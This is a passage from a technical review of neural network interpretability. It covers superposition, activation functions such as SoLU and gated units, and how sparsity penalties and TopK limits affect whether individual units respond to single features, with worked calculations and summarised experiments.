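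Dorrell and colleagues derived a necessary and sufficient condition for the optimal code to separate any number of sources in a linear autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input. The code separates the sources if the smallest convex region around the data encloses an ellipse whose shape depends on the minimum of each source and the correlations between sources. Otherwise, it mixes at least some of them. For the two sources above, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the full square of possible values but not inside a square with a large corner missing. In one dataset, removing a single point turned a separated code into a mixed one. Across many datasets, the condition predicted separation, but a measure of statistical dependence didn't.

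The idea also held in nonlinear networks. In one task, a ReLU network received an image with one bright pixel and output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, hidden units represented either region or position when the two varied independently. Removing corner combinations, such as the lowest region with the lowest position, made the units increasingly mix the two. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not, even though it also made region and position dependent.

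In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) extended the exact condition to inputs that are any linear mixture of the sources. When two sources have similar effects on the input, a penalty on weights encourages similar encodings, which can make the code mix sources it would otherwise separate, or the reverse. The paper also proves that if the responses of non-negative units differ enough from one another, every optimal code contains those same responses. Single units are then informative, because no rotation of the code would do equally well.

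### More features than units

So far, each feature could have its own unit. If there is only one unit for the two features of the first example, it can either represent one feature and drop the other, or represent both with opposite signs, as $h = f_1 - f_2$. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, worked out the reconstruction error for each choice. Dropping a feature gives a squared error of 1 whenever that feature is present, or $p$ on average. The shared unit, read out as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$, gives the right answer unless both features are present. In that case they cancel and the readout misses both, which gives an average error of $2p^2$.

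Sharing is therefore better when $p$ is below 1/2. At $p = 0.01$, it reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. The threshold falls to 1/3 if the readout guesses the average value $p$ for the dropped feature instead of zero, because the error without sharing is then $p(1-p)$. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout of $h$ explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

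This is superposition in its smallest form. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it with small autoencoders that compress $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and reconstruct them as

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx + b)$$

Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$, and the training loss weights the squared error of each feature by its importance $I_i$. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

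$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the model represents more features. The second is interference, the error that arises when one feature's direction overlaps with another's. In the linear model, interference always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature, so the model represents the $m$ most important features and ignores the rest.

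A ReLU changes this balance. When only one feature is active, a negative overlap pushes the other outputs below zero, where the ReLU removes the error. A negative bias can do the same for small positive overlaps. Overlap does harm mainly when several features are active at once, which becomes very uncommon as features get rarer. With five features in two dimensions, the model represented only two features when all were always active, four when each was absent 80 percent of the time, and all five at 90 percent.

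Elhage and colleagues also varied the importance and rarity of a second feature in a model with only one dimension. The model ignored the feature, gave it the whole dimension or put it in superposition, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The two-feature calculation shows why the change is abrupt. As $p$ falls below 1/2, the shared code's error drops below the dedicated code's, and the best weights jump from (1, 0) to (1, −1), which physicists would call a first-order phase change.

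The hidden layer in these experiments is linear, so it has no privileged basis, but adding a ReLU to it creates one. In a model with ten features and five ReLU units, every unit was monosemantic when features were present at least half the time. When features were present 8 percent of the time or less, every unit was polysemantic. At 4 percent or less, each feature activated a pair of units, and five units form exactly ten pairs. Elhage and colleagues picked the best of 1,000 trained models at each setting, so these results are better evidence of what is optimal than of what a single training run would find.

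A network trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 hidden units showed the same trend. All its units were monosemantic when features were present 30 percent of the time, and all were highly polysemantic when features were present 0.1 percent of the time. At frequencies in between, important features tended to have their own units while less important ones shared units.

### Sharing out capacity

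Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explained this division by treating dimensions as a limited budget. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature whose direction is orthogonal to all the others has capacity 1. Two features that share a dimension with opposite signs have capacity 1/2 each, and an ignored feature has capacity 0. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. At the optimum, adding capacity must reduce the loss at the same rate for every feature with partial capacity, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if its rate is still above this shared rate at capacity 1, and it gets none if its rate is below the shared rate even at capacity 0.

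They solved the problem exactly for a model that must compute a weighted sum of squared features, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with fewer units than features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

$$(k-1)\sum_i\left(\|W_i\|^2-v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

where $k$ is the average of $x_i^4$, which is 3 for a Gaussian. Larger values of $k$ make interference less important compared with representing each feature at the right strength. If $k$ is at most 3, each feature gets a full dimension or nothing. If $k$ is larger, features share dimensions when their importance $v_i$ lies between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$, a threshold that depends on the number of dimensions available.

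For a feature that is present with probability $p$ and is equally likely to be positive or negative, the kurtosis is $k = 1/p$, so sharing begins when $p$ falls below 1/3. At $p = 0.2$, features share dimensions if their importance is between 50 and 100 percent of the threshold. At $p = 0.01$, the range widens to between 2 and 100 percent. The exact figures apply only to this model, in which positive excess kurtosis encourages features to overlap, even though it helps ICA find individual features.

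Capacity measures how much features overlap, regardless of whether they align with units. Rotating all the directions together leaves every $C_i$ unchanged, so units can mix features thoroughly even when each feature has a full dimension, as in the code rotated by 45 degrees. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap of feature directions rather than by the responses of units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) makes a similar point about whole computations, which can occupy separate parts of activity space without dedicated units.

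### Rare features and costly activity

In the rotation example, the rarity of features makes an L1 cost favor separate units, while in the toy models it makes sharing units worthwhile. These results are compatible because the rotation example has enough units for every feature and concerns only how to arrange the features among them, whereas the toy models have too few units and must either share them or drop features.

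Combining the two costs makes this clear. Suppose that the loss is the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the L1 cost, where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty. With two units for two features, both the aligned and the turned code have zero error, so the activity cost alone decides and rare features get separate units. With one unit, dropping a feature costs $p + \lambda p$. Sharing the unit with opposite signs costs $2p^2 + 2\lambda p(1-p)$. Sharing is therefore better when

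$$2p(1-\lambda) < 1-\lambda$$

For any $\lambda$ below 1, this reduces to $p < 1/2$, the same threshold as without a penalty. With a larger $\lambda$, the penalty on activity exceeds the error it prevents, so the unit should stay inactive. The penalty that separates features when there are enough units does not affect the choice here.

Non-negative units can't use opposite signs, so sharing may require extra activity. For example, two units could represent three rare features by the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If active units always have strength 1, representing the third feature adds an activity penalty of $2\lambda$ each time it appears, while dropping it adds an error of 1. For $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1, dropping it gives the lower total. The two remaining features then each have their own unit, but only because the code no longer represents the third.

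A similar trade-off occurs with weight decay. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), small weight decay led to strong superposition, and the model represented nearly all features. Large weight decay reduced the number of represented features to roughly the number of dimensions, so a purer code can be a sign that the network represents fewer features.

### How many units are enough?

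*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) derives a threshold for the number of units in a layer of a network trained to classify. The threshold is the number of independent feature dimensions that the labels depend on, rather than the total number of features in the data. If a layer has at least that many units, the part of an optimal code that affects the classification is a linear function of the features. Each unit represents exactly one feature if the layer has exactly that many units, the features follow exponential distributions within each class, and activities are non-negative and use energy. With fewer units, the optimal code is generally nonlinear, so features may not correspond to directions in activity space.

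Zhou and Klindt varied the layer's size from two to ten units in a test with eight relevant dimensions. Nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones when the layer had fewer than eight units, and the difference disappeared at eight. In separate experiments with equal numbers of units and features, ReLU units gradually aligned with single features when the features were sparse and non-negative. Units without a ReLU continued to respond to mixtures of features, as did ReLU units when the features lay on a sphere.

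Language and vision probably involve far more features than a layer has units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes this, and also that far fewer features than units are active at any moment. Shi and colleagues review results for codes in which at most $k$ of $d$ features are active at once. Sparse optimization, which searches for the few features that explain the activity, can recover the active features from on the order of $k\log(d/k)$ units. A single linear readout with a fixed error tolerance needs at most on the order of $k^2\log d$. For ten active features out of a million, ignoring constants, that is about 115 units for the first method and 1,400 for the second, compared with a million if every feature has its own unit.

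These figures assume a code that is well designed for recovery, which trained networks may not learn. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error of simple autoencoders, and these bounds are tight when features are very rare. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that when features tend to occur together, overlap can strengthen the signal instead of corrupting it. Weight decay can favor this arrangement because the alternative, filtering out interference with a ReLU, needs squared weights that grow with the number of represented features.

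The direct remedy for a shortage of units is to add more. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that toy models with more units per layer were more monosemantic but needed more computation, and that simple attempts to offset this with sparsity made performance much worse. The learning rate also affected which solution a given architecture reached. Higher rates gave more monosemantic units and a slightly lower loss, so training at lower rates had missed a better solution. Random initial weights can also leave units polysemantic, even when there are enough units for every feature.

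## Can the choice of activation function align units with features?

The activation function that each unit applies to its input gives a layer its privileged axes. Network designers choose this function, so changing it is a direct way for them to influence whether features line up with units.

### What activation functions do to the axes

Most recent language models use smoother functions than ReLU. GELU multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $x$. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies $x$ by the sigmoid of $x$. Both behave like ReLU for large inputs, but an input of −1 becomes −0.16 under GELU and −0.27 under SiLU, while ReLU sets it to zero. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes this as smooth control over a unit's response in place of strict sparsity.

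A unit that looks silent may still pass on information through these small values. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that, for certain units, reversing the sign of the negative outputs harmed a language model more than removing those outputs did.

Gated functions give each unit two sets of input weights. The most common one, SwiGLU, computes

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$$

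In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out that such a unit can be strongly active in either direction. If the input matches both sets of weights, $h$ is large and positive. If it matches the gate but is opposed to $w_{\text{in}}$, $h$ is large and negative, and the unit subtracts its output pattern instead of adding it. A description of the unit has to explain both cases.

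All these functions act on each unit separately, which privileges the unit axes. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) moved the privileged directions to test whether activity follows them. In one autoencoder for handwritten digits, the activation function in a 24-unit layer (tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1) acted along 48 directions other than the unit axes. After training, the layer's activity clustered around those 48 directions and not around the unit axes.

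In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird removed the special directions altogether. One set of networks applied tanh to each unit, and the other applied it only to the length of the activity vector:

$$f(x) = \tanh(\|x\|)\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

The ordinary version turns (3, 0.5) into (1.00, 0.46), which is closer to the diagonal. The rotation-symmetric version gives (0.98, 0.16), which points in the same direction as the input. In autoencoders trained on small photographs, the ordinary version produced narrow clusters along the axes or the diagonals between them, whereas the rotation-symmetric version mostly produced a smooth spread. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them, gave a similar contrast. Bird measured the layer before the activation function, so the clusters formed because training adapted the earlier weights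 to the function that followed, not because the function squashed the activity directly.

Bird's experiments establish a cause of alignment, but an aligned cluster doesn't necessarily contain just one feature. In a diagonal cluster, several units are active together.

### Softmax linear units

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues designed an activation function specifically to make units easier to interpret. They started from GELU, which is close to $x$ times the sigmoid of $1.7x$, and replaced the sigmoid with a softmax. A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1 and strongly favor the largest number. The result is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

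$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The table works out three of their examples and adds the vector (2, 2, 2, 2).

| Input | Output | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | 5.83 | 2.69 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.79 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 2 | 0.5 |

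In the first row, the large activations almost eliminate the small ones. The second and third inputs have the same length, but SoLU preserves 95 percent of the length when one unit carries the activity and only 25 percent when four units share it. A feature therefore has more influence on the next layer if it has its own unit.

This competition is cruder than the one in sparse coding, where units inhibit each other in proportion to the overlap of their patterns. Under SoLU every unit inhibits every other, so two unrelated features that are both present weaken each other, as the two 4s do in the first row. (A TopK layer, which keeps only the K largest activations, applies a harder form of the same competition.)

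SoLU alone made units much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU, which subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. With this change, models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

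LayerNorm can also undo the effect of SoLU. SoLU shrinks the vector (1, 1, −1, −1) to (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06), which has mean 0.19 and standard deviation 0.25. LayerNorm, ignoring its learned scale and offset, then returns exactly (1, 1, −1, −1). A pattern spread over many units can thus pass through SoLU as small activations and regain its full size in LayerNorm.

LayerNorm gives the same output when all its inputs are multiplied by a constant, so the denominator of the softmax cancels:

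$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

A network that used $xe^x$ instead of SoLU would compute the same thing, so SoLU affects the computation only through its steep growth. Raising an input from 1 to 4 multiplies $xe^x$ by about 80. A strongly active unit therefore still dominates the layer, but when no unit is strongly active, the layer passes on the patterns spread across many units. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the models have two tiers of features, some aligned with units and others hidden in the small activations.

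The researchers looked for the second tier in a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they matched this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the result matches the hypothesis. The drop in performance and its recovery also suggest that the models need superposition. This evidence is weaker because the LayerNorm, originally added to fix problems with the scale of the activations, may have helped training in other ways too.

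### The blinded test

To find out whether SoLU helped, Elhage and colleagues compared ordinary and SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They drew 60 units at random from each of the ten models and mixed them. Some of the researchers then evaluated the units without knowing which model each came from. For each unit, an evaluator spent one or two minutes reading about 20 text snippets that activated it strongly. They counted a unit as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations.

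In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35 to about 60 percent. At 64 layers it rose only from 33 to 42 percent. With 60 units per model, the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points. The gain at 64 layers could therefore easily be due to chance, while a gain of 25 points at four different sizes could not. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. The largest model's units may represent ideas too sophisticated to recognize in two minutes, or SoLU may work differently in very deep networks.

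They also tested 60 units from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. Its share of interpretable units was about halfway between those of the other two models, so some of the improvement in the main comparison may come from the extra LayerNorm.

The units were often very specific. One responded to text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, and raised the probability of the mixed-case fragments that occur in such text. Three others responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English. A unit in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they were counts of people.

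### Why the strongest examples can mislead

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this test. A unit's strongest examples show only whether it responds to one feature when it is strongly active. They had hoped that this would reflect the unit's behavior in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations. SoLU is such a design because it makes large activations dominate and leaves room for other features among the small ones.

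For example, suppose a unit responds with strength 1 to one feature and 0.2 to each of nine others, and all ten are equally common and appear one at a time. Its 20 strongest examples will all contain the first feature, so it passes the test. But that feature accounts for only 36 percent of the unit's total activation. An evaluator would have to look at examples that activate the unit weakly or moderately to find the other nine.

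Another weakness of the test is that it includes few examples where the supposed feature is present but the unit is inactive, so evaluators could mistake a unit that responds only to some mentions of music for a general music unit. The test can also miss units whose meaning is simple but hard to guess. One of the three evaluators was less willing to ignore small activations and judged only about 20 percent of the ordinary units interpretable, compared with about 60 percent of the SoLU units. So a stricter standard doesn't necessarily reduce SoLU's advantage, although this evaluator too saw only text that activated each unit strongly.

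### Equal loss, different units

Changing the activation function may not be necessary if ordinary functions already allow feature-tuned solutions that training happens to miss. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger explored this possibility in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. Their inputs contained 512 possible features, each present with probability 1/64, so an average of eight were present at a time. A fixed random projection compressed the inputs into 64 dimensions, and a network with 1,024 ReLU units had to recover the features.

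Because they knew the true features, they could measure tuning without human judgment. They divided each unit's response to its strongest feature by the sum of its responses to all 512, and called the unit monosemantic if the ratio exceeded 0.999. The unit with nine weaker features in the example above would score 0.36.

The learning rate strongly affected tuning but had little effect on the loss. At low rates, most units were polysemantic. At the highest rate in one set of runs, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic units.

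The monosemantic units had moderately negative biases, which suppress interference as in the toy models of superposition. A rough calculation shows how large a bias this takes. Two random vectors of length 1 in 64 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/8 in magnitude. With eight features present, each with a strength between 0 and 1, a unit aligned with an absent feature receives interference with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A bias of −0.4 would keep the unit inactive about 97 percent of the time when its feature is absent, but a strong instance of the feature would still activate it.

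Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with all biases near −1. At first no unit was active, so the network couldn't learn. A small weight decay on the biases alone moved them slowly towards zero until units began to respond and the network started learning. They turned the decay off for the second half of training, so the final networks were solutions to the original task without a penalty. These networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with comparable loss, and did about as well as the best network trained with an L1 penalty on activity. The method also worked with GELU, but only for initial biases close to −1, near the lowest point of the GELU curve.

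Even these networks kept a group of about 65 polysemantic units, close to the number of input dimensions. Together, these units computed a roughly linear function of the input that adjusted the network's confidence in its answers.

The result depends on having enough units. Networks that started with negative biases had slightly lower loss than the others when they had more than 512 units, but slightly higher loss with 256 to 512. The solutions became polysemantic when features were common, and almost no monosemantic units remained once about 128 features were present at a time. On the harder task of computing absolute values, negative biases weren't enough without a high learning rate or slower weight decay. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU, but stopped without a clear result because those networks behaved so differently.

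### Later work on gated and smooth functions

SoLU did not become a standard component. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls SoLU transformers uncommon and notes that this limits tools built for them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes SoLU as an early attempt and concludes from the LayerNorm problem that a local constraint may not remove the incentive for superposition. It is also unclear whether designers should want feature-tuned units at all. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity and capacity increased together.

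Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) made the most direct recent comparison of common activation functions in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units on artificial data that fell into 25 or 50 clusters. The correct output in each cluster depended on a different direction of the input or, in the last of three tasks, on three directions. The networks received no cluster labels.

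They called a unit specialized if its weights aligned closely with the directions relevant to one cluster, and monosemantic if that cluster also supplied more than half of its activation energy (its mean squared activation). The table gives the percentage of active units that met both conditions, calculated by multiplying the two shares they report. ReGLU is a gated function like SwiGLU, but with ReLU as its gate.

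| Activation function | 25 clusters | 50 clusters | 50 clusters, three directions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10 | 22 | 24 |
| GELU | 36 | 49 | 56 |
| ReGLU | 42 | 75 | 95 |
| SwiGLU | 41 | 27 | 36 |

ReLU's percentages are low partly because its networks used over 3,300 active units, far more than the others. In all three tasks, the ReLU networks had the highest absolute number of units that met both conditions.

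Activation functions that output exact zeros seem to help align units with features. In every task, specialized units drew a larger share of their energy from their own cluster with ReLU than with GELU, and with ReGLU than with SwiGLU. The average share was at least 94 percent for ReGLU and between 59 and 67 percent for SwiGLU. Smooth functions probably score lower because they let weak responses to other clusters through.

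However, these tasks favor feature-tuned units, because each input belongs to only one cluster and there are at least 80 units per cluster. A language model has to represent many features at once. The criterion is also lenient enough that the unit with nine weaker features would meet it, because squaring the activations raises its main feature's share from 36 to 74 percent.

*Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for small transformers with gated layers. On a measure of how far a response concentrates on a single frequency, individual units scored only 0.17, while the layer's leading principal component scored 0.48. The networks had learned a structured representation, but it was rotated away from the unit axes. The choice between SiLU and GELU for the gate made little difference.

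If exact zeros do make units more selective, returning to ReLU might sacrifice little performance. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) found equivalent final loss with ReLU and SiLU, and slightly better task accuracy with SiLU. But that comparison concerned speed and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the ReLU models' units were easier to interpret.

Other researchers have stopped trying to align features with units. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) treats individual units as an artifact of the chosen functions. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, removed the nonlinearity from the gate, so that each hidden unit simply multiplies two weighted sums of the input. Any output of the layer is then a quadratic function, which they decompose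 as

$$x^TQx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

The matrix $Q$ comes directly from the weights, and its eigenvectors $v_i$ are interpreted instead of the hidden units. Many different sets of hidden units can produce the same $Q$, so it doesn't matter whether individual units are feature-tuned. The layers performed almost as well as SwiGLU in language models. In a network that classified pictures of clothing, the leading eigenvectors were localized edge detectors, such as one for the gap between trouser legs.

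## Do sparsity penalties and limits on active units make each unit respond to one feature?

Activation functions such as softmax linear units encourage sparse activity indirectly, through competition between units. Designers can also target sparsity directly, by adding a penalty on activity to the training loss or by allowing only a fixed number of units to be active at once.

### Penalties and limits

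Suppose a unit's best activity without an L1 penalty is $b \geq 0$, and changing it to $h$ raises the loss by $\frac12(h-b)^2$. With a penalty of $\lambda|h|$, the best activity becomes $\max(b-\lambda, 0)$. If $\lambda = 0.5$, activities of 2, 0.8 and 0.3 become 1.5, 0.3 and 0. The penalty sets the weakest activity to zero, but it also reduces the other two by 0.5. A penalty on squared activity would shrink all three in the same proportion, and none would reach zero.

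TopK with $K = 2$ would turn the same three activities into 2, 0.8 and 0. A network can't get around this rule by rescaling its activities, as it can with an L1 penalty, because only the ranking matters. But $K$ is the same for simple and complicated inputs. TopK can also produce dead units, which never learn because they never rank in the top $K$ and gradient descent adjusts only the units that do.

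Both methods are older than large language models. In 2008 Lee, Ekanadham and Ng trained a deep belief network, a stack of layers trained one after another, with a penalty that held each unit's average activity near a low target. In 2013 Makhzani and Frey introduced the k-sparse autoencoder, which uses TopK. Today researchers most often use both methods in sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a finished model's activity using only a few active units at a time.

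How selective the units become depends heavily on the settings. In *MonoLoss*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 units on the activity of three image models. For each unit, they took the images that activated it and calculated the share belonging to the most common ImageNet class among them. The average share was between 13 and 34 percent with TopK ($K = 64$), but between 0.2 and 3.7 percent with an L1 penalty. The L1 penalty was probably too weak, so the comparison shows that a network can have one and still have almost no selective units, but not that L1 penalties are worse in general.

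### One active unit, several features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, argue that limiting activity cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. They had hoped to eliminate superposition by making activity sparse, and even trained models in which only one unit was active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual units still responded to several features.

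They explain this with a small example. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally likely and never occur together, and each determines a different next token. The network has a single unit, which is either on or off. Its loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. This is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

If the unit detects only A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to choose among three tokens, so the loss is $\frac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the unit responds to both A and B, the model always chooses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The polysemantic unit therefore gives the lower loss, even though there is no superposition.

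The feature determines the unit's state, so the loss equals $\ln 4 - H$, where $H$ is the entropy of that state. Entropy is highest when the unit is on half the time, which is also when Barlow's nerve fibers had the greatest capacity. A unit that detects one rare feature is nearly always off, so its state carries little information.

The result changes if we add units while still allowing at most one to be active:

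| Number of units | Lowest loss with one feature per unit | Lowest loss if a unit responds to two features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| 2 | ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 | ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 |

With two units, the network can use one for A and one for B, and leave both inactive for C and D. It can also use one unit for A and B and the other for C, and leave both inactive for D. Each code fails to distinguish one pair of features, so the two have the same loss. With three units, A, B and C can each have their own unit, D can be represented by leaving all three inactive, and the loss can fall to zero. The argument of Bricken and colleagues therefore depends on having fewer units than features.

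The limit on activity does prevent one kind of mixing. If two units could be active together, they would be enough for zero loss: both on for A, only the first for B, only the second for C, and neither for D. Each unit would then respond to two features. The limit rules out this code, but the network then needs a third unit to reach zero loss.

When units are very scarce, mixing has a large advantage. With 1,000 equally likely features and 99 units that each respond to one feature, the network can't tell the other 901 apart. The loss is $0.901\ln 901 \approx 6.1$, not much better than the 6.9 it would have with no units. With ten features per unit, the loss is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. Unequal frequencies favor giving common features their own units, though. If A made up half of the data in the four-feature example, a unit that detected A alone would do as well as any other single unit.

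The loss function also matters. If the model instead minimizes the squared error between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right token and 0 for the others), both codes in the one-unit example have the same average error, ½. Bricken and colleagues note that squared error can produce such ties, or favor one feature per unit if some features matter more than others. They therefore expect sparsity to work better in sparse autoencoders, which minimize squared error, than in language models.

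The example is a convincing explanation only if the models with one active unit had fewer units than features. Bricken and colleagues don't say in their argument how wide those models were, but any layer of ordinary width probably has fewer units than general text has features.

### Features that occur together

A limit on active units can make units mix features even when there is a unit for every feature. Suppose a network has one unit for each of two features, A and B, but only one unit may be active at a time. Each feature occurs alone with probability $q$, and both occur together with probability $r$. If each unit outputs only its own feature, the network omits one feature whenever both are present, which gives a squared error of 1.

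Now let the first unit's output pattern turn from (1, 0) towards B, to $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and let this unit handle both A alone and the two features together. The average error becomes

$$q\sin^2\theta + r\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

For small angles, the first term grows with the square of the angle, while the second falls in proportion to the angle. Some rotation therefore lowers the error if the features ever occur together. The best angle satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2r/q$, which gives about 6 degrees if $r$ is a tenth of $q$ and 32 degrees if they are equal. The first unit then adds some of B to the output even when only A is present. The second unit is inactive when both are present, so its inactivity no longer means that B is absent.

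*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) develops a general theory of such effects in sparse autoencoders. It attributes polysemantic units to features that often occur together, whether or not they are correlated, and to the need for the autoencoder to be both sparse and accurate. The rotation in the two-feature example would likewise occur even if the features were independent.

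If $K$, the limit on active units, is too small, units have to cover combinations of features. If it is too large, the network can use dense codes in which every unit is polysemantic. The number of features present varies between inputs, so no fixed $K$ can suit all of them.

### Collisions at the start of training

Even if the best code has one feature per unit, training may not find it. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, showed that features can end up sharing a unit by chance while other units remain unused. They trained an autoencoder with $n$ features and at least as many hidden units, $m$. Each input contained exactly one feature, and an L1 penalty acted on the hidden activity. If the vector $W_i$ holds the weights from feature $i$ to the hidden units, then apart from constants it changes according to

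$$\frac{dW_i}{dt} = (1-\|W_i\|^2)\,W_i - \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,W_j - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(W_i)$$

The first term makes the vector grow towards length 1, the second pushes apart features whose vectors overlap, and the third, the L1 penalty, pulls every weight towards zero with the same force.

Early in training, interference between features is weak, so whether a weight grows depends mainly on the other two terms, growth and the sparsity penalty. The growth term increases a weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks it at a constant rate, so a weight grows only if its size exceeds $\lambda/(1-\|W_i\|^2)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, this threshold is 0.1 when $\|W_i\|^2$ is 0.9, and 0.5 when it is 0.98. As the threshold rises, weights shrink to zero one after another until each feature activates a single unit, usually the one that had the largest weight at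 the start.

The L1 penalty thus aligns features with units, but any given pair of features can align with the same unit, with probability $1/m$. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the unit stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the features can share the unit without interference, as in the code $h = f_1 - f_2$. The loss is then as low as with two separate units, so minimizing it does not separate the features.

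With $n$ features and $m$ units, the expected number of shared units is about $n^2/4m$. For 256 features, that is 64 shared units in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096, and the experiments followed this trend. Bringing the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 units, so adding width is an inefficient way to remove this kind of polysemanticity. Lecomte and colleagues suggest changing the training process instead. For example, one could duplicate a shared unit, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training, in the hope that each copy would take over one feature.

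The model depends on its hidden units being able to take negative values, which ReLU units can't, and on its features never occurring together. If features did occur together, those that share a unit would sometimes cancel. A reader of the original post predicted that shared units would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if this happened often enough. The researchers agreed that the assumption of no co-occurrence mattered but considered it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features seldom coincide. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a workshop paper on the same phenomenon, reports that noise in the units can also cause it.

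It is unclear how often such accidents happen in real networks. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity comes from a shortage of dimensions and how much from other causes.

### A language model with eight active units per layer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, provide the best evidence that a limit on active units can work in a language model. They trained 35 five-layer transformers on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer computes

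$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x))$$

The layers had between 256 and 16,384 units. Some models had no limit on active units, while others allowed at most $K$ active units per layer for each token, where $K$ was 8, 16, 32 or 64. In the model that the researchers studied most closely, each layer had 8,192 units, and at most eight of them (about 0.1 percent) could be active for any one token.

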